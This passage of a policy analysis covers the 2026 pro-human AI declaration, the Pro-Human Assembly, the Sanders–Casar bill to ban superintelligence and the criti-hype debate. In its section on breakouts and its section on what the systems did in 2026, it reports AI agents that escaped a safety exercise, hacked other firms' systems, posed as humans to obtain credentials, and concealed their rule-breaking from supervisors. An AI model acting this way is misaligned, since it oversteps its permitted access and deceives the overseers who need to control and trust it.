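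More than 40 organisations backed the declaration when it came out, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. By December 2026, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had backed it. The number of organisations makes the alliance look stronger than it is. A list from April includes a travel guide, a home builder and an audiobook narrators' association, and it names several groups twice.

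The better-known signatories do come from both sides. PauseAI, Encode and the campaign group ControlAI signed, and so did Public Citizen, TechEquity, the Tech Oversight Project, SAG-AFTRA and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, which helps run the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Meredith Whittaker also signed, though she had dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI as a "ghost story". Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy gives up nothing by agreeing to prohibit it, and can sign for the clauses on liability and privacy.

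Mustafa Suleyman's signature is harder to interpret. He co-founded DeepMind and later led AI at Microsoft, where in 2025 he set up a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He may think his project would meet the declaration's conditions, in which case the clause does not yet bind anyone confident in their own methods.

The AFL-CIO, which would have been the declaration's most valuable signatory, did not sign it. The Future of Life Institute told journalists that it had, and The Verge printed the claim. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, and The Verge corrected its article after the Future of Life Institute corrected the information. The distinction matters because the federation's leaders would have had to answer to its member unions for endorsing a ban on superintelligence.

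Even the Tech Institute signed with reservations. In a supplemental statement, it supported "the spirit" of the principles and affirmed the five headings, which falls short of accepting all 33. It added eight policies, including collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection and civil rights for workers. These covered much of what the declaration left out. The Tech Institute also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable and asked people to recognise the technology's limitations. Both points are closer to AI ethics researchers' arguments than to the Future of Life Institute's warnings.

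### What the poll measured

The institute published an online survey of 1,004 likely voters alongside the declaration. It had conducted the survey with the polling firm Tavern Research on 19 and 20 February. Respondents chose between two opposing positions on five broad questions, but were asked only whether they agreed with individual principles, including the ban on superintelligence. The results below come from Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

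| Institute's position | Alternative | For the institute's position | For the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI should serve people, with humans in charge and companies accountable | AI should move fast, without heavy rules, and markets should decide what works | 80% | 10% |
| People decide what to delegate and can stop systems | AI gets more independence, for speed and scale | 77% | 11% |
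| Prevent monopolies and share the benefits broadly | Concentration is natural, and policy shouldn't punish size | 69% | 16% |
| AI should not replace relationships, and children need extra protection | AI may be a tutor, coach or companion if users want | 73% | 15% |
| Companies are responsible for harms, under clear standards | Focus on real negligence and fraud, with light oversight | 72% | 15% |
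| Prohibit superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Disagree | 69% | 9% |

Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 73 percent chose the first position in the top row and 14 percent chose the second. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89 percent chose the first. The institute reports a margin of error of 4.7 points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points, so after weighting, the survey is about as precise as a random sample of 435 voters. The lower precision doesn't matter for gaps of 60 or 70 points.

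The poll's wording matters more, because the first position in the top row combines human control, child protection, privacy and accountability, and few people would vote against all of those at once. The alternative leaves out the opponents' strongest argument, that China would take the lead if America slowed down. House Speaker Mike Johnson was making that argument by September. The poll is good evidence that voters of both parties distrust a lightly regulated AI industry, but much weaker evidence that they would still support a ban on superintelligence after hearing from the other side.

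The institute, a charity that cannot endorse candidates, also committed up to $8 million to an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. On 9 March it announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on a form for reporting harm from AI companions and a training curriculum for crisis counsellors. This was one of the alliance's first practical results, and it concerned a present harm.

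### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the institute gathered its allies for the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long event at a Washington hotel a few blocks from the White House. C-SPAN broadcast it live, and the New York Times reported that several hundred people attended. Amodei had called for slower AI development three days before the assembly, and Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" the day before it.

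Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders warned that AI could escape human control with catastrophic consequences, and that Bannon praised him for summarising the risk so well. They described the companies in similar terms. Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making the decisions, and Bannon accused AI executives of wanting the public to bear the risks while they kept the profits.

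Sanders and Bannon disagreed about most of what the government should do next. Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred an executive order. Sanders also wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. A president could not easily do both, because a treaty needs China's cooperation. None of the declaration's principles mentions China or any other country, so it did not address this dispute.

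Other speakers raised their own concerns. Two parents whose children had killed themselves described the children's earlier conversations with chatbots. The actress Ashley Judd spoke about AI's bias against women, a subject missing from the declaration. Alex Bores and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, also appeared, as did Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, although her federation had not signed the declaration.

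Some speakers hoped for quite different results from the event. Before the assembly, Weingarten told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that she wanted Democratic politicians to promise to make safety as important as innovation, and that she expected this to help "turn the tide" in the election. Bannon presumably did not want to help elect Democrats. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, wanted both parties to see AI as a central issue in the midterms. She also ruled out accepting a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the kind of deal that could split the alliance.

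The same day, more than 50 organisations launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition (Project Liberty, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI*, 2026). Its listed co-founders include Aguirre and the investor Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty. The coalition plans to coordinate policy, test messages and help design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". The word "open" may cause trouble, because many catastrophic risk advocates fear powerful models that anyone can download.

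The speakers won little support in Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. But on the day of the assembly, Johnson said that Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI development. If Bannon's presence was meant to win over Republican leaders, it had not yet done so.

### The quarrel over right-wing partners

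The harshest attack on the assembly came from the left, in Joseph Kishore's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) on the World Socialist Web Site. Kishore accused Sanders, Shuler and Weingarten of legitimising the "fascist right" by sharing a platform with it, and argued that the event would confuse and demobilise people who oppose Trump. Besides Bannon, he objected to another speaker, Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First. Her earlier group, Women for America First, organised the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol. He also objected to Blackburn, noting her pledge to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships".

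Kishore also attacked the institute for taking $10 million from Musk and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Buterin while its speakers denounced oligarchs. He brought up its 2022 offer of $100,000 to the foundation of *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish publication that has spread antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute has said it withdrew the offer and paid nothing.

The site belongs to a Trotskyist movement that regards union leaders as obstacles to workers, so its anger at Weingarten doesn't show what AI harms groups think. But its case against Kremer doesn't depend on those politics. Humans First has been part of the alliance from the start. It signed the declaration, and Allen, one of its senior fellows, was in New Orleans.

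Weingarten had already defended such partnerships in March, telling Nguyen that lawmakers could withstand pressure from the teachers' union alone but would be nervous if several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives demanded the same thing. Her argument relies on numbers and doesn't require the partners to trust each other. Bannon said on stage that he and Sanders disagreed about the president but were trying to rise above partisanship. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026) quotes the programme, in which the organisers wrote that "centering our common humanity" kept the event "grounded in trust".

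Javorsky offered a different justification. She said participants in New Orleans kept telling her that nobody would "have the luxury" of debating other issues unless they got this one right. This argument works for people who think AI may soon escape human control, but it is unlikely to persuade those who doubt that or who face a more immediate threat. The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* reports that Bannon has set aside his disagreements with progressives over immigration. An immigrant who could be deported can't set them aside so easily. Margaret Mitchell made the same complaint about the pause letter in 2023, when she called ignoring active harms a privilege.

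The answer to Kishore therefore depends on what the right-wing partners contribute. An AI harms group has a reason to accept the discomfort if they bring Republican votes for a law that would otherwise fail. If they bring only an audience, Bannon gains respectability from Sanders and the group gets little in return. By December the alliance could point to Florida's reporting form, but it had not won a federal law.

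The most detailed argument for joining came from the harms side, in *The Critics are Right* by Bracy, the head of TechEquity. She writes that she had never met 97 percent of the people in New Orleans, yet found them "remarkably aligned" on how to govern AI. She thinks the left talks too much about abstractions such as algorithmic bias and too little about children, relationships and the dignity of work, which conservatives and churches discuss well. She also criticises colleagues who dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete, because it is changing society whether or not it ever matches human intelligence. Bracy doesn't think the declaration is a political programme. She warns that Bannon's side is already building one, and wants progressives to build theirs on the same foundation before conservatives define the issue.

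Her strategy has a drawback for her own movement. TechEquity leads a California coalition that includes civil rights groups, and she finds it hard to interest the public in work like theirs on biased hiring and lending software. If campaigners choose issues by how strongly people respond to them, they may leave out the people this software rejects, as the declaration did.

Conservatives have had suspicions too. In July, Curtis (2026) alleged in the Townhall article *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* that left-wing activists were behind the right's revolt against AI. A Republican politician who joins the alliance can expect that accusation, just as Sanders can expect Kishore's.

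### Who stayed out

Several of the best-known AI harms groups were missing from the April list of signatories, including the AI Now Institute, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and Food & Water Watch. None appears to have published a reason. They may have objected to the partners or the text, or they may never have been asked to sign. Food & Water Watch, at least, did not object to banning superintelligence, since it was promoting a ban to its own supporters by September.

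The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which signed the spring letter asking Congress to protect workers, was not on the April list either. No civil rights or immigrant organisation seems to have publicly condemned the assembly. These groups had the clearest grounds to object to Blackburn and Bannon, but in 2026 their disputes with the Trump administration were more urgent than a conference about AI.

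The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, was also missing in April, so both sides had absentees. But its lobbying arm joined a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the day after the assembly, along with Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. The letter was narrower than the declaration and far easier to turn into a bill. The progressive groups that signed it worked with a conservative partner without sharing a stage with Bannon.

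## The bill to ban superintelligence and the dispute over hype

On 23 September 2026, a week after that letter to Senate leaders, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would make building superintelligence a crime, pause work on the most advanced AI, and create a federal department to regulate it. Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The sponsors come from the left, but they use the same argument catastrophic risk advocates have made since 2023, which many people on the left still regard as free advertising for AI companies.

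### The breakouts and a resignation

Sanders and Casar first announced the bill on 3 September, after a summer in which several companies admitted losing control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and broke into the firm's systems to look for the answers to their assigned task. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it.

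An August essay in Common Dreams, *Progressives Must Confront AI*, adds that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws and pretended to be human to get login credentials. Some acted as managers and delegated work to others. According to the essay, the agents left each other over 100,000 messages, while Sanders's office spoke of tens of thousands.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also quotes some of the messages, including "We should obey collective", which makes the agents sound like conspirators. The Common Dreams essay is more careful, saying that the incidents don't prove AI is conscious or plotting, only that the agents pursued the goals they had been given by methods their makers neither expected nor controlled.

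Sanders's office also overstated the evidence on biology. It said that people had used AI to create new viruses, and that this showed AI could help make weapons able to kill tens of millions. The Common Dreams essay describes what appears to be the same research, in which scientists used AI to design complete viral genomes. Sixteen of the designs worked, but they were viruses that infect bacteria. The work shows that AI can help design a functioning virus, but not that it can design one that spreads among people, which would be much harder.

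The announcement cited Meta's promise to "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, and similar commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic. Sanders's office complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which on 18 August had announced a voluntary two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios.

Five days after the announcement, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reported that other researchers backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI act as people intend), called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent.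 Jonathan Richard Schwarz, formerly of Google DeepMind, had turned down offers from other AI companies because they were concentrating power, a concern that anti-monopoly campaigners share.

Coxon's resignation led Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist and the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, to call the next day for a pause in advanced AI development. He said the plan he had published in July, for a federal AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, did not go far enough (Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026)). William Lawrence, a House candidate in the same state, co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and had won his primary partly by campaigning on data centers. He asked for a pause on both AI models and data center construction, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of an AI-made bioweapon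 or a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy was too great.

### What the bill would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, defines superintelligence as a system that can either "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition had narrowed by the time they introduced the bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify.

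The change substantially affects which models the bill would cover. Suppose a model equals people on 40 of 100 kinds of mental work and beats them on 10. The summary might have covered it, but the introduced bill would not, since 10 out of 100 is far from most. As reported, neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, and a model can easily beat one and lose to the other.

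The bill also bans systems that show any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, modify its own functions, automate AI research, and get around restrictions to hack into computers.

The pause, a separate measure, would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of that size would cost about $5.6 million, compared with about $56 million for 10^26 operations. The pause would stop a fair number of start-ups, although catastrophic risk advocates usually tell anti-monopoly groups that compute thresholds leave start-ups alone. Unlike the state laws, it has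 no lighter duties for firms with less revenue.

According to Stan, the pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and get approval before release. The timing would depend mostly on the president, whereas Sanders's data center bill leaves the end of its freeze to Congress. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and write lenient rules, while one who disliked the department might leave posts empty, which would prolong the pause.

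Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Sanders again urged Trump to reach a deal with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

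The sponsors' summary contains nothing on wages, layoffs, discrimination, copyright or electricity bills. Sanders had covered some of those subjects in other bills, such as the data center moratorium and a June proposal for a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock. Keeping them separate answers one of Nat Purser's complaints about the moratorium, that it tried to solve too many problems at once. It also means the ban would directly give AI harms activists little beyond a regulator that could keep a product off the market.

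### Would it outlaw today's systems?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill's ban on precursors covers much more than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of the listed traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. By that description, the leading labs' current systems would be illegal.

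Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes most regulation of this kind, but the objection is sound on the wording it quotes. The ban on possession makes the problem worse, because a university lab that downloaded a model able to find and exploit software flaws would possess a system with a listed trait. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so the lab could not defend itself by saying it meant no harm.

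The sponsors' summary suggests a milder reading, because it says the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". A developer might then keep a model after training it not to hack. But someone would have to check that the ability was gone, and skill at AI research is hard to separate from skill at programming, which many customers pay for. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true of the pause but does not address the complaint about the precursors.

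The bill's breadth could appeal to a few AI harms activists, because those who think companies should never have released these products have no reason to object to a law that takes them off the market.

### Support and prospects

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan. In results released on 9 September, 68 percent said they would support a proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligent programs, and 25 percent said they would oppose it, according to Common Dreams. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans.

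The voters probably gave most of their answers before Coxon's resignation the day before, so the poll is unlikely to reflect the alarm the resignation caused. The poll's weakness is that it asked about the ban and the pause together, so nobody can tell how many respondents wanted the ban without the pause. The Future of Life Institute's February poll found almost the same support for a conditional ban, 69 percent, but only 9 percent disagreed. The two questions differed in several ways, but the extra opposition to the bill is roughly what one would expect when a general principle becomes a bill with an immediate effect. Neither poll asked respondents to weigh prison terms or the possibility of China taking the lead.

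The bill's backers included people who build AI. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, ‘slow it down’* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Some catastrophic risk advocates withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

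Other members of Congress offered smaller measures. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents (Common Dreams). On 29 September, Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned to introduce a broad AI bill that included a temporary ban on AI that builds better AI.

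In an interview released on 11 November, Casar moved towards that narrower target, proposing a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. He thought some Republicans might support it. The larger bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, had not become law by early December. Newsweek reported that Sanders was still urging a ban then, in a speech in which he called AI a national emergency. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the larger bill if it does not pass before 3 January 2027.

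### The criti-hype argument

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. He was complaining about critics who accept a company's claim that its technology will transform the world and argue only that the change will be for the worse. Vinsel wanted critics to study whether a technology works as described before warning about it.

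His essay appeared almost two years before ChatGPT, and its main targets included critics of social media, such as the makers of the film *The Social Dilemma*, who assumed that platforms could manipulate their users at will. The charge can therefore apply to AI harms activists too. A union that warns that AI will replace half its members is repeating an executive's forecast, just as a catastrophic risk advocate may be.

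Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, apply a similar argument to the whole industry in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They treat "AI" as a marketing term for many different products, and describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. In their view, people who promise abundance and people who predict extinction are on the same side, since both tell the public that an all-powerful technology is coming. An employer who believes this may replace skilled staff with a poor substitute, or threaten to. The talk of superhuman machines also hides the badly paid people who label data and filter violent material so that the products work.

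On this account, the Sanders and Casar bill helps the companies because it would write their most flattering claim into federal law. Voters who hear that a chatbot maker should face the same penalties as someone building a nuclear weapon will conclude that the chatbot is extraordinarily powerful, and their employers may conclude the same.

Leigh Phillips, a left-wing science writer, replied in *Jacobin* that September under the headline "AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk." The two claims are compatible. A burglar alarm company profits from fear of burglary and may exaggerate the danger, but burglaries do happen, and estimating how many requires evidence about burglaries rather than about the company's profits.

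*Progressives Must Confront AI* makes the case at greater length to the people most likely to doubt it. Its author, a veteran of antiwar and anti-racist campaigns, used to rank AI below war, climate change and authoritarianism, and now calls the race to build ever stronger AI "the most urgent threat humanity faces". The essay argues that AI already makes readers' other causes harder to win, by helping governments watch people, companies control workers and armies choose targets, and it does not ask readers to drop those causes. Researchers ask whether an AI system will do what people intend, and the essay adds the political question of which people, since a system that perfectly obeyed a dictator would also be a disaster.

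Much of the dispute comes from conflating what AI systems can do, whether companies profit from warnings about them, and what governments should do.

### What the systems did in 2026

Bender and Hanna deny that language models understand anything. Nothing that happened in 2026 refutes this, because a break-in shows what a system did, not whether it understood anything. They also suggest that the products can't do much of what companies advertise, but recent evidence is against them. Finding an unknown flaw in a protected network, exploiting it and dividing the work among many agents is a job that skilled people are paid well to do. By early September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others had all acknowledged that their models had got into other organisations' systems.

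In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate covers tasks with clear goals, which much human work arguably lacks. But the acceleration METR describes is an early form of the self-improvement that critics in 2023 considered imaginary.

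The sceptics have a stronger case about who was to blame. In its September assessment of its own four incidents, Anthropic reported that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. It also found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Leaving a testing network open is an ordinary and serious mistake, and the headline "AI escapes" is kinder to the company than "company fails to secure its tests". Gebru and colleagues made this point in 2023, when they warned that talk of uncontrollable minds shifts responsibility away from builders. The companies were still responsible for the negligence, even though the agents' abilities made it dangerous.

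It is unclear how far these abilities are from those needed to kill everyone. Hubinger knows the systems well, but no incident so far can confirm or refute his forecast of more than 10 percent. Someone can accept all the evidence of what the agents did in 2026 and still think extinction very unlikely.

### Whether companies gain from the warnings

Companies do gain something. According to the Common Dreams essay, OpenAI argued after the summer's break-ins that developers must build automated defences fast enough to stop AI attacks. OpenAI, whose own agents had broken out, would thus help to sell the protection. Trump's speech to the United Nations shows a broader benefit, since a president who believes that superintelligence decides which country wins will want American companies to hurry.

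Opponents have also used the warnings against the companies. Sanders cites executives' statements as evidence for his bills, and the subscribers suing the labs over a slowdown pact built their case on similar material. The warnings are low-risk publicity as long as Congress does nothing, but much riskier if Congress passes a law with prison sentences.

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". His denial is weak evidence, but he also gave up a job at one of the most sought-after companies in the industry and accused it of gambling with people's lives, which makes it unlikely that he was promoting it. The criti-hype argument is much stronger against executives who warn about AI and keep building it than against researchers who resign.

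The warnings could be true even if AI companies profit from them. But the profit motive is a reason to look for evidence the companies don't control, such as tests by outsiders and reports from the organisations that AI agents broke into.

### Policies that do not depend on the answer

Many policies make sense both to someone who thinks chatbots are an overpriced fraud and to someone who thinks their successors may kill everyone. Most of the policies in the table are among the demands in the Common Dreams essay.

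| Policy | Reason for someone who thinks AI is mostly hype | Reason for someone who fears catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tests before release | Tests expose products that don't do what the seller claims | Tests can find dangerous abilities in time |
| Compulsory incident reports | Customers and victims learn about failures | Officials learn early about loss of control |
| Liability for harm | Companies can't blame a "mind" for a faulty product | Companies pay for some of the risks they take |
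| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can reveal exaggeration and mistreated workers | Staff can reveal hidden dangers |
| Disclosure of a data center's energy use and purpose | Residents learn what they are paying for | Officials can locate large training runs |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | People could misuse DNA without AI's help | AI may help more people misuse it |

Agreement on the principle would not settle which tests to require. Sceptics would want tests of accuracy and bias in ordinary use, while catastrophic risk advocates would want tests for hacking and weapons design. An evaluator with a fixed budget would have to divide it between the two kinds of test. But a law can require both without either side having to say that the other is right about superintelligence.

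Lawrence's double pause could appeal as much to people who think the largest models waste electricity and rest on stolen work as to Coxon, because they lose nothing if training stops. They would object mainly to the sponsors' reasons. The Common Dreams essay argues instead for a narrower moratorium, on new facilities and chips meant for training the largest models, which would spare hospitals and universities. Because it includes chips, it would also limit expansion at existing sites, the main gap in measures that only withhold permits for new buildings. It would be difficult to enforce, though, since companies can use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and regulators would depend on companies to admit which use they intend.

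Doubts about a Department of Artificial Intelligence don't depend on how capable AI is either. Teachout warns that companies find new regulators easier to control, and her warning applies whether AI is fraudulent or dangerous.

Casar's skinny bill would be the hardest for the two camps to support together. Its ban on recursive self-improvement would do little for people who doubt that AI can improve itself, or whose immediate worry is an employer's hiring software. The larger bill requires products to be approved before release, which nurses and civil rights groups could use. If Casar drops that requirement to win Republican votes, the bill will have a better chance of passing, but AI harms activists will have fewer reasons to campaign for it.
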